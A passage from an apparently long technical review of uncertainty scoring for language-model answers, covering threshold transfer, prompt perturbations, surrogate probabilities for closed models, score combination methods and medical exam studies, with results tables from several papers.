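MARS averages token log-probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. LARS is a small transformer, trained on graded answers, that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities as input.

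Most methods have errors below 0.05 on Llama when the threshold comes from TriviaQA itself. With thresholds from GSM8K, the errors differ more between methods. The error for semantic entropy never exceeds 0.073 on either model, while the error for LARS reaches 0.289 on GPT-4o mini, more than half of the maximum. Only semantic entropy, Eccentricity and MARS stay below 0.10 throughout. Tests in the other direction, with GSM8K as the test set, gave similar results.

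Unsupervised scores can also have unstable thresholds. INSIDE, which compares the activations of several sampled answers, has the largest error, 0.295 on Llama. DegMat's thresholds are unstable too, even though its scores always lie between 0 and 1. Verbalized confidence misses its targets on Llama even with a threshold from TriviaQA, probably because the model states only a few different numbers. If half of the errors share one value, there may be no threshold that catches exactly 60% of them.

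A score can have low average recall error and still be useless, because the metric counts only wrong answers and ignores how many right answers the system rejects. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error close to zero, because a threshold of 0.2 would catch about 80% of the wrong answers in any dataset. The metric is therefore best read together with AUROC or PRR. Semantic entropy's stable threshold is an advantage for a system whose questions change, but on short answers semantic entropy often ranks errors slightly worse than sequence probability does. Plain sequence probability was not among the 19 methods, but its scores depend on length, so a threshold set on long solutions is unlikely to work well on short answers.

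### Typos, chat history and prompts that urge confidence

Another way to test transfer is to keep the questions the same and change the prompt around them. Bakman and colleagues tried three such changes on TriviaQA and GSM8K with the same two models, and measured PRR before and after each.

Randomly replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting one character in a question had little effect on most methods' PRR, even when the question contained two such typos.

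Earlier conversation also did little harm to most methods. The researchers put three previous questions and answers before each new question, either from the same dataset or from the other one. Of the methods tested, only AttentionScore performed clearly worse. On GSM8K with GPT-4o mini, earlier math problems even improved the scores based on token probabilities, perhaps because they served as worked examples.

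Prompts that urge confidence hurt performance more. For Llama, the researchers added an instruction that began "Be confident in your responses" and told the model to avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o mini, they used an automated search to find a similar prompt. Performance fell on several combinations of model and dataset, most for probability-based scores on GPT-4o mini, while consistency methods declined less. The search may have produced a stronger attack than the hand-written instruction, so the results don't show that GPT-4o mini is more vulnerable than Llama.

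An instruction like this could come from an ordinary company as well as an attacker. The company might tell its assistant to give clear, direct answers because customers prefer them. PRR captures only part of the possible harm. If the instruction lowered every uncertainty score by the same amount, PRR would stay the same, but more errors would pass a threshold chosen without the instruction.

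## Studies of closed models and borrowed probabilities

Users of a commercial model see only what its interface returns. They don't get activations, so they can't use probes or density methods. Whether they get token probabilities depends on the model. In November 2023 neither GPT-4 nor Claude 1.3 provided them, as Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) note in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, although OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 did. In 2025 Tao and colleagues computed a token-probability score for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, but gave none for the Claude models they tested or for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. A missing score doesn't prove that the interface withheld the probabilities, since some open Gemma 3 models lack one too.

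When a closed model returns only text, a user can still compare repeated answers or ask the model for its confidence. Counts of sampled answers can also replace some probabilities. LM-Polygraph estimates sequence probability as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so if seven of ten samples are "Paris", the estimate is 0.7. A user can also take probabilities from an open model or train a classifier on measurements of the text.

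### Text-only scores on three chat models

Vashurin and colleagues tested 18 text-only scores on GPT-4o mini and on the instruction-tuned versions of Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. These are the PRRs of six of them on CoQA (free-form answers) and MMLU (multiple choice):

| Score | GPT-4o mini, CoQA | GPT-4o mini, MMLU | Stable LM, CoQA | Stable LM, MMLU | Mistral, CoQA | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
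| EigV (entailment) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Stated number, after written reasoning | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Stated number, several guesses | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Phrase chosen from a list | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| P(True), repeated | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

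Consistency methods perform best on CoQA with all three models, and also on TriviaQA. On MMLU, stated confidence has a clear advantage only with GPT-4o mini, where all five prompts that ask for a number beat every consistency score. Three of the five prompts beat EigV with Mistral, while the best two only match it with Stable LM.

Vashurin and colleagues used special prompts to get an answer together with a confidence, and general instructions for the other scores. The two kinds of method therefore scored slightly different answers, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

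Averaged over the three datasets, GPT-4o mini's stated number after reasoning has a PRR of 0.40, close to EigV's 0.42. It takes two exchanges with the model, whereas EigV needs a whole set of samples. The two methods are not as close for the smaller models. With Stable LM, the stated number has a PRR of 0.13, compared with 0.38 for EigV.

### Numbers against hedging words

Having the model choose a phrase from a list was the worst method on GPT-4o mini, but Tao and colleagues found that hedging words did better than stated numbers on the same model. They asked the model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and careful hedging wherever it was unsure. They then deleted the number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the remaining text sounded. A judge that reads the whole response can make finer distinctions than a short list of phrases allows.

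These are AUROCs on MMLU-Pro for some of the closed models:

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 0.525 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |

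Hedging words do better than stated numbers overall across the 80 models, but this advantage doesn't extend to the stronger closed models. It is large for Claude 3 Haiku, whose stated numbers are barely better than chance, and absent for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Grok 3 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini all do slightly better with numbers.

Token probabilities come last wherever the table includes them, but the table uses a weak version of the score, which averages over the whole response, including the explanation. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, the probability of the chosen letter alone worked well for GPT-4 Turbo. Even the averaged score was the best calibrated for GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.176 for the stated number and 0.166 for hedging.

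Tao and colleagues checked the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, on invented sentences such as "Laura believes it is doubtful that their boss owns a blue car", which combined 13 hedging phrases with 30 names and 20 statements. The judge's estimates followed the strength of the phrases, which shows that it can put them in order but not that it responds only to hedging. In the main test it also saw the question and the explanation, so its rating may partly reflect its own view of whether the answer was right, rather than the confidence expressed by the model being tested.

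### Taking the probability from Llama 2

Shrivastava and colleagues used a second model on purpose. A surrogate model is an open model whose token probabilities stand in for those of a closed one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The closed model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The surrogate, the base version of Llama 2 70B, answers the same question independently, and the researchers record the probability of the option it picks.
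3. That probability becomes the confidence in the closed model's answer.

The surrogate never evaluates the closed model's answer. If GPT-4 picks A, while Llama 2 gives A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer still gets a confidence of 0.9.

The tests used up to 250 questions from each of 12 datasets: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (elementary science), MedQA (medical exams) and eight MMLU subjects. The researchers compared the surrogate's probability with the closed model's stated confidence, using the best of 24 prompts. Their "AUC" is what other papers call AUARC, and random scores give a value equal to the model's accuracy.

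| Answering model | Accuracy | AUC, stated | AUC, surrogate | AUROC, stated | AUROC, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.1% | 0.590 | 0.719 | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.646 | 0.657 |

The surrogate performs better in every row, but its lead in AUROC falls from 0.19 on GPT-3.5 to 0.01 on GPT-4. Stronger models state more informative confidences, and Llama 2's probabilities are less predictive of those models' errors, both of which help narrow this lead. Llama 2 has an AUROC of 0.738 on its own answers. For GPT-4, adding the surrogate's probability to the stated confidence worked better than using either alone.

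### Why another model's probability helps

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4's stated confidences were coarse. It used only eight different values across all 12 datasets and gave 0.9 on half of the questions, so no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones within that half. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values.

Fine gradations are useful only if they are related to GPT-4's errors. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the same questions are difficult for the models. They measured the correlation between the questions that two models answer correctly, which was 0.39 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 is right on about 88% of the questions that Llama 2 70B gets right and about 53% of those it gets wrong. For Llama 2 13B, the figures are about 82% and 66%,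 so its errors are less useful for predicting GPT-4's.

A stronger model's confidence can also help predict whether a weaker model's answers are correct. Scoring GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's stated confidence raised the AUC by 5.7 percentage points over using GPT-3.5's own. This supports the idea that different models find the same questions hard, because the borrowed scores were coarse too. Tests by Tomov and colleagues also support it, since disagreement between newer model families worked well as an uncertainty measure on TriviaQA.

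### When the surrogate knows too little

The same percentages show the method's main weakness. If GPT-4 is right on about half of the questions that defeat Llama 2, then low confidence from Llama 2 will often cast doubt on a correct answer. The problem should be worst where the closed model's knowledge goes furthest beyond the surrogate's. The results by dataset broadly fit this expectation:

| Dataset | GPT-4 accuracy | Llama 2 accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, surrogate |
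|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 91% | 91% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Computer security | 80% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| College chemistry | 52% | 46% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| MedQA | 74% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Conceptual physics | 81% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 84% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The surrogate's three highest AUROCs are on the three datasets where the models' accuracies are closest, and its lowest is on TruthfulQA, where they are furthest apart. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may be confident on questions that a better model answers differently. The AUROCs for individual datasets are uncertain because GPT-4 made few errors on some of them, such as US foreign policy, where it got only 9% of the questions wrong. A mediocre surrogate can still be worth using when the stated confidence is little better than guessing, as it is on physics.

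A surrogate can also miss errors. If the closed model misinterprets a question that the surrogate answers with high confidence, the closed model's wrong answer receives a high confidence score. The procedure cannot prevent this because the score does not depend on the closed model's answer.

Borrowed probabilities are also poorly calibrated. For GPT-4, their average ECE was 0.242, compared with 0.164 for stated confidence. Their ECE on OpenbookQA was 0.370, because GPT-4 answered 94% of the questions correctly and Llama 2's probabilities were far lower than that. Rescaling the probabilities using some graded answers from the closed model could correct this.

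All 12 datasets are multiple-choice. On open-ended questions, the probability of the surrogate's answer would also depend on how that answer is worded, and a user can learn nothing about the closed model from the wording.

### Scoring text that another model wrote

A surrogate could instead read the closed model's answer and compute the probability of each token in that answer. This would take the answer into account, but Vashurin and colleagues object to tests built this way. They cite the 2023 paper that introduced SelfCheckGPT, in which people marked texts from one model and a proxy model supplied the token probabilities. They argue that the texts differ too much from what the proxy would have written, which biases the measured performance of the scores.

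Suppose the closed model writes "Marie Curie was a native of Warsaw", and the proxy would have written "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". The proxy may give "a native" a low probability even if it gives "Warsaw" nearly all the probability for her birthplace. The difference in style then counts as uncertainty about the fact in the score. Each unusual word also changes the context for the tokens that follow.

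Vashurin and colleagues avoid the problem in their own biography test by scoring each text with the probabilities of the model that wrote it, though every new text then has to be marked. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid it by having Llama 2 score only the answer it picked itself, so its confidence may be for a different answer from the closed model's.

How serious the objection is depends on the purpose of the test. A proxy's probabilities are poor evidence of how well a score works on the model that wrote the text. But someone who only wants to catch a closed model's errors can judge a proxy by its AUROC for detecting them, and differences in style would matter only as far as they lowered the AUROC.

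### A classifier trained on altered questions

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, keep the measurements on the closed model itself and learn how to combine them. They query the model repeatedly in five ways:

- with the original prompt and different decoding methods;
- with a paraphrase, made by translating the text into French and back;
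- with some sentences in a different order;
- with one sentence repeated;
- without common words such as "the" and "are".

The changes apply to the supplied passage if there is one and otherwise to the question. For each of the five, the researchers count the distinct meanings among the answers and measure their average word overlap. Another feature records whether one part of a longer answer contradicts another. Logistic regression turns these features f₁, f₂ and so on into a probability:

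P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)))

The method fits the weights w and the constant b to 1,000 graded answers, so it is supervised, but it needs only text from the model.

The tests covered GPT-4 and three open models: Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Flan-UL2. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4:

| Dataset | DegMat | Stated confidence, average of five | Trained classifier | Classifier trained on another model |
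|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

The classifier's AUROC is higher than that of the best untrained score by 0.02 to 0.05 on GPT-4 and by 0.08 on average on the open models. Giving the other methods the same number of queries changed their AUROCs by at most 0.01, so the extra queries don't explain the lead. The classifier uses 25 queries per question, with five answers for each of five query types. With three answers per type, its AUROC on TriviaQA falls to 0.93, just below that of averaged stated confidence. Training on only 250 graded answers lowers it to 0.92.

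GPT-4's stated confidence looks far better here than in the tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, where its AUROC was about 0.65. Averaging five estimates breaks up ties, and the questions are free-form instead of multiple-choice. The marking also differs, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The marking may also favor the classifier over the untrained scores. In both training and testing, Pedapati and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE score against the reference is above 0.3, so the classifier can learn ROUGE's biases. A second marking by GPT-4 gave similar results, but only for summaries.

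The table's last column gives the most useful result for closed models. A classifier trained on an open model's answers loses at most 0.03 when applied to GPT-4's answers to questions from the same dataset, so a developer might not need any graded answers from the closed model. The features still come from GPT-4's own responses, unlike a surrogate's probability, and only the weights are learned from the open model's answers. Those weights were similar across models, and on SQuAD, for example, word overlap after reordering sentences was the most important feature for all four.

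Pedapati and colleagues did not test transfer between datasets, and they expect it to be harder. On TriviaQA, which supplies no passage, most of the leading features measured agreement between answers to the original question and answers to its paraphrases. A classifier might learn on SQuAD to rely on sentence order, which would be of little use on a one-sentence trivia question.

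## Experiments that combine several signals

The classifier of Pedapati and colleagues did better than any single score because it weighed several measurements at once. Other researchers combine scores more simply, by multiplying two of them, merging rankings or taking an average. This usually helps only if each score carries information about errors and the scores go wrong on different answers. Four invented scores show why:

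| Answer | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| AUROC alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| AUROC when averaged with A | – | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Scores A and B each put a different pair of answers in the wrong order, and their average ranks all the answers correctly. Score C makes the same mistake as A, so averaging the two doesn't help. Score D is no better than chance, and averaging it with A loses the information in A. Many published scores overlap in the way A and C do, since Agnimo and colleagues found that several of the best ones rank answers in much the same order.

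### Multiplying probability by disagreement

Semantic entropy and SAR already use both token probabilities and repeated samples. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that these methods combine the two badly. A model can give two answers with the same meaning very different probabilities, so averaging those probabilities adds noise. The average also describes the question as a whole, whereas the user sees one particular answer. CoCoA therefore scores that answer y directly:

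CoCoA = u(y) × (1/M) × Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ))

Here u(y) is the answer's own uncertainty, and g is the answer's similarity, from 0 to 1, to each of M sampled answers. This uncertainty can be the negative log-probability, the same quantity averaged over tokens, or the mean token entropy. An answer with a probability of 0.5 has a negative log-probability of 0.69. If its average similarity to the samples is 0.9, its CoCoA score is 0.07, and if the average is 0.2, the score is 0.55.

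If the two uncertainties are multiplied, the product is close to zero whenever either one is. This happens when a model repeats the same improbable mistake in every sample, because the samples barely disagree. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead, which rejects more answers but accepts fewer doubtful ones.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, with the same seven datasets as the LM-Polygraph benchmark. These are the mean PRRs for greedy answers, with negative log-probability as the answer's own uncertainty:

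| Task | Model | Sequence probability | Best other score | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama | 0.409 | 0.414 (SAR) | 0.451 |
| Questions | Mistral | 0.475 | 0.462 (SAR) | 0.509 |
| Questions | Falcon | 0.475 | 0.483 (DegMat) | 0.511 |
| Translation | Llama | 0.399 | 0.455 (SAR) | 0.519 |
| Translation | Mistral | 0.383 | 0.438 (token entropy) | 0.497 |
| Translation | Falcon | 0.356 | 0.473 (token entropy) | 0.505 |
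| Summaries | Llama | 0.328 | 0.369 (perplexity) | 0.378 |
| Summaries | Mistral | 0.287 | 0.204 (perplexity) | 0.330 |
| Summaries | Falcon | 0.201 | 0.201 (DegMat, EigV) | 0.257 |

CoCoA scores highest in every row. Its gain over sequence probability is 0.11 to 0.15 on translation but only about 0.04 on question answering. It does not lead on every individual dataset. On MMLU, sequence probability alone scores 0.01 to 0.02 higher than CoCoA for all three models, and on TriviaQA with Llama, DegMat scores 0.622 and CoCoA 0.597.

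Translation from German with Llama comes closest to the invented case of A and B. Alone, sequence probability has a PRR of 0.456 and average dissimilarity has a PRR of 0.453, while their product has a PRR of 0.582. The results for summaries with Llama are harder to explain, because dissimilarity alone has a PRR of 0.024, yet multiplying sequence probability by it raises the PRR from 0.328 to 0.378. A score that is useless alone can still help if it cancels out something irrelevant in the other score, and that may be happening here.

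The summarization results also conflict with those of the LM-Polygraph benchmark. Here, sequence probability beats DegMat and semantic entropy on Llama and Mistral, but in the benchmark it did far worse than both. Mistral 7B's summaries had an average AlignScore of 0.80 in this test and 0.07 in the benchmark, so the scoring must have differed. Vashurin and colleagues compared each summary with the article.

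### Why the product beat the sum

Vashurin and colleagues also found that adding the two parts worked worse than multiplying them. They conclude that addition fails to capture how confidence and consistency interact. A difference in scale seems a simpler explanation. The negative log-probability of a long translation can be 20 or more, while the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the sum is almost the same as the log-probability alone. On Mistral's translations from German, the PRR is 0.459 for the sum, 0.451 for sequence probability alone and 0.598 for the product. When the log-probability is averaged over tokens, the two parts are closer in size, and the sum nearly matches the product (0.564 and 0.568).

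The choice of similarity model matters more. The main results use a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. With AlignScore instead, CoCoA's PRR on the same Mistral translations falls from about 0.60 to 0.445, slightly below that of sequence probability. On TriviaQA and CoQA, an NLI model usually works a little better than the default. Vashurin and colleagues advise users to pick a similarity function for each task, but doing that well requires graded examples.

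The independent evaluation by Hobelsberger and colleagues in October 2025 found smaller benefits. CoCoA ranked answers barely better than sequence probability did, and it did worse on GSM8k. This conflicts with the original results less than it seems to, because the evaluation covered only question answering, where CoCoA had gained least in the original tests. The evaluation also measured similarity with an NLI model.

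Hobelsberger and colleagues also applied their TriviaQA filter, which keeps only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8, to GSM8k and BoolQ. It raised accuracy from 68% to 89% on GSM8k, discarding 61% of the answers, and from 79% to 91% on BoolQ, discarding 67%. The researchers don't report results for a filter based on sequence probability that keeps the same number of answers, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from combining signals.

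### Merging rankings and backing off

HUQ merges rankings instead of adding scores because density scores and log-probabilities have different units. In the versions Stacey and colleagues tested, HUQ uses only the rank from sequence probability when a question resembles the training data. When the question is unfamiliar, it combines that rank with one from a density-based probe.

This makes sense if unfamiliarity is itself a warning of error. But it gives the trained probe more influence on unfamiliar data, which is where probes proved least reliable. Stacey and colleagues propose the reverse in Hybrid Back-Off, which relies on a probe for familiar questions and on sequence probability for the rest. It has three steps:

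1. Compute the question's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and find its rank r when it is placed among the distances of the N training examples. The relative rank is R = r ÷ (N + 1).
2. Give sequence probability a weight of w = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise.
3. Convert both uncertainty scores to ranks among the test answers, and combine them as w × (rank by sequence probability) + (1 − w) × (rank by the probe).

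A question with an R of 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe, which is SAPLMA on a middle layer. The probe never counts for more than half. These are the PRRs on short answers with Llama 3.1 8B, for the five kinds of training data in ProbeDrift:

| Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | MedQUAD only | Three summary sets | SamSum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
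| Density probe with sequence probability as an extra input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HUQ with the same density probe | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Hybrid Back-Off scores at least 0.57 under every shift, but in the last three columns it only matches sequence probability because it barely uses the probe there. Its gains are mainly on the same dataset and in the leave-one-out setting. With Gemma 2 9B, however, the gain on the same dataset is only 0.03 (0.67 against 0.64), and in the leave-one-out setting it scores slightly below sequence probability (0.61 against 0.64).

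On familiar data with Llama, the combination beats both the probe (0.63) and sequence probability (0.57), so the two must make partly different mistakes. It does so even though the probe has little influence. If test questions are spread over the same distances as the training questions, half of them are scored by sequence probability alone, and the probe's average weight is one eighth.

The researchers chose between two versions of Hybrid Back-Off by testing them on SciQ, one of the three datasets in the average. This choice hardly affects the result. Without SciQ, its average PRR is still 0.66 in the same-dataset setting and 0.59 in the leave-one-out setting.

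Hybrid Back-Off fails on long answers because sequence probability is uninformative there. The probe alone has a PRR of 0.32 on both models when trained on the matching dataset. Hybrid Back-Off lowers this to 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, just as averaging score A with score D made score A worse. With other training data, Hybrid Back-Off has a PRR between −0.10 and 0.03.

The method also needs the whole test set at once, since it ranks each answer against all the others. A live system, which receives questions one at a time, could rank each new answer against a stored set of earlier ones, but those ranks would become misleading if the kinds of questions changed.

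### Breaking ties with a surrogate

For closed models, Shrivastava and colleagues mix the confidence that the model states with the probability that a surrogate, Llama 2 70B, gives to its own answer:

confidence = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate probability

The best α was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude 1.3. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the 12 multiple-choice datasets:

| Answering model | Stated confidence | Surrogate | Tie-breaking, α = 0.001 | Best mixture |
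|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.692 | 0.699 |

Combining a model's stated confidence with a surrogate model's confidence helps most on GPT-4, where both signals are informative. GPT-3.5's stated confidence is close to guessing, so the combination is no better than the surrogate alone.

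Most of the benefit comes from breaking ties. Suppose GPT-4's stated confidence is 0.9 for two answers, and the surrogate's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. With a surrogate weight α of 0.001, the combined confidences are 0.8994 and 0.8999. The surrogate's probabilities determine the order of these two answers, but they can't raise an answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 above them. GPT-4's stated confidence was 0.9 on half of the questions, so there were many ties to break. On GPT-4, an α of 0.001 achieved 87% of the best mixture's gain in AUROC.

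A smaller surrogate, Llama 2 13B, also helped, achieving 66% of the larger surrogate's gain in AUARC. The results still depend on whether the surrogate can answer questions on the subject. On TruthfulQA, where Llama 2 70B predicted GPT-4's errors poorly, the best mixture lowered AUROC from 0.665 to just under 0.65.

Adding the surrogate also improved a method that samples GPT-4 five times and combines its stated confidences, raising its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.741. The surrogate therefore does more than break ties between rounded confidence scores, though it helps less when the main signal is better.

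### Averaging 19 scores

Bakman and colleagues combined all the scores they had tested on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, using 100 labelled examples to put them on a common scale. They compared three ways of preparing the scores:

- Raw scores stay as they are.
- Normalized scores have the mean subtracted and are divided by the standard deviation, which requires example questions but no labels.
- Calibrated scores go through isotonic regression, which needs the labels.

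They then combined the prepared scores by averaging them, fitting a linear model, training a decision tree, or counting how many scores exceeded a threshold, among other rules. The linear model learns a weight for each score:

combined score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₉s₁₉

These are the PRRs of some combinations:

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8k, Llama | GSM8k, GPT-4o mini |
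|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Average of calibrated scores | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores did worse than the best single score in all four settings, because the scores with the largest values dominate the average. The linear model on calibrated scores gained 0.03 or 0.04 in three settings and nothing in the fourth. The decision tree did far worse than the best single score in all four settings, probably because 100 examples are too few to train a tree with 19 input variables.

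On mathematics, averaging the scores did worse than using the best single score, even after normalization or calibration. An average gives weak scores as much influence as strong ones, whereas a linear model can learn to give the weak ones little or no weight. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o mini, the simple average of normalized scores did best, perhaps because most of the scores were informative there and the linear model had too few examples to find better weights.

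These results depend on more labels than the 100 examples. Two of the 19 methods, LARS and SAPLMA, had already been trained on 18,000 and 13,000 labelled answers, including some from TriviaQA and GSM8k. Without these two methods, the best score from a single method on TriviaQA with Llama falls from 0.78 to 0.68. The best combination of the other 17 scores 0.75, clearly better than any one of them but still below the best trained method alone.

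For users without labels, the most relevant result is for the average of the 17 normalized scores. On TriviaQA, the average reaches 0.74 on Llama and 0.82 on GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the best individual score. On GSM8k, it is below the best individual score by 0.03 on Llama and 0.01 on GPT-4o mini.

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that averages any selection of confidence scores, using either default weights or weights tuned on questions with reference answers. During tuning, the model that wrote the answers also grades them unless the user supplies another grader. If that model's self-assessment is one of the scores, tuning may give it too much weight, because the grades and the self-assessment can contain the same mistakes.

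### Hindsight and cost

These comparisons pick the best single score using results on the test questions, but a user has to choose in advance and will sometimes choose a worse one. The best result is also partly luck. If 19 methods all had a true PRR of 0.70 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured PRR would average about 0.74. The real effect is smaller because errors on shared questions are correlated, but it still makes the best single score harder for a combination to beat. An ensemble that only ties with that score may therefore be the safer choice.

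Choosing the best ensemble after seeing the results can also exaggerate its advantage. Bakman and colleagues report gains of up to 0.06, but that figure comes from the best of 17 combinations in its most favourable setting. A fairer test would fix one combination in advance and compare it with the single score that did best on the 100 labelled examples. The tie-breaking rule of Shrivastava and colleagues comes close to being fixed in advance, since any sufficiently small α gives the same order.

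These methods differ greatly in what they require. Tie-breaking takes one run of a second model and no labels. CoCoA needs a set of extra samples and a similarity model, and Hybrid Back-Off needs access to activations and, in these tests, 1,800 graded answers. The full ensemble of Bakman and colleagues requires about 17 extra generations per question: five samples, five paraphrases of the question with an answer to each, and two self-assessments. For short trivia answers on GPT-4o mini, an improvement in PRR from 0.77 to 0.83 may justify the extra generations. On mathematics, the same average of normalized scores needs just as many generations and does worse than the best single score.

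## Studies in medicine and other expert fields

Medicine is an obvious use for uncertainty scores because a wrong answer could harm someone, which makes the extra computation easier to justify. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reports an early test. The researchers sampled 41 answers to each MedQA exam question from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and used the number of matching answers as the confidence. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

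Later medical studies reach different conclusions about which score works best, largely because they use different tasks. Some use multiple-choice exams, some have the model give an open-ended diagnosis, and one has it estimate the probability that a patient has a disease.

### Exam questions answered with one letter

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each model replied with only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability of the letter's token. For each model, they also found the probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for seven of the models:

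| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Share right above the threshold | Share right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

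The probability of the answer letter was clearly better than stated confidence on all nine models. Stated confidences were multiples of five and mostly above 80, so many right and wrong answers had the same score.

The published rates imply that about 28% of GPT-4o's answers fall below the threshold and that these include 87% of its errors. The figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same questions. The threshold also rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 99% counts as doubtful, although a doctor who saw the raw number would probably find it reassuring.

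The advantage of the letter's probability also held for exam questions in Chinese and French, but the small models did much worse on questions from mainland China. The AUROC of the letter's probability on those questions was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* tested how well newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated but ranked third in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, but its overconfidence put it fifth in calibration.

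### Exam questions answered at length

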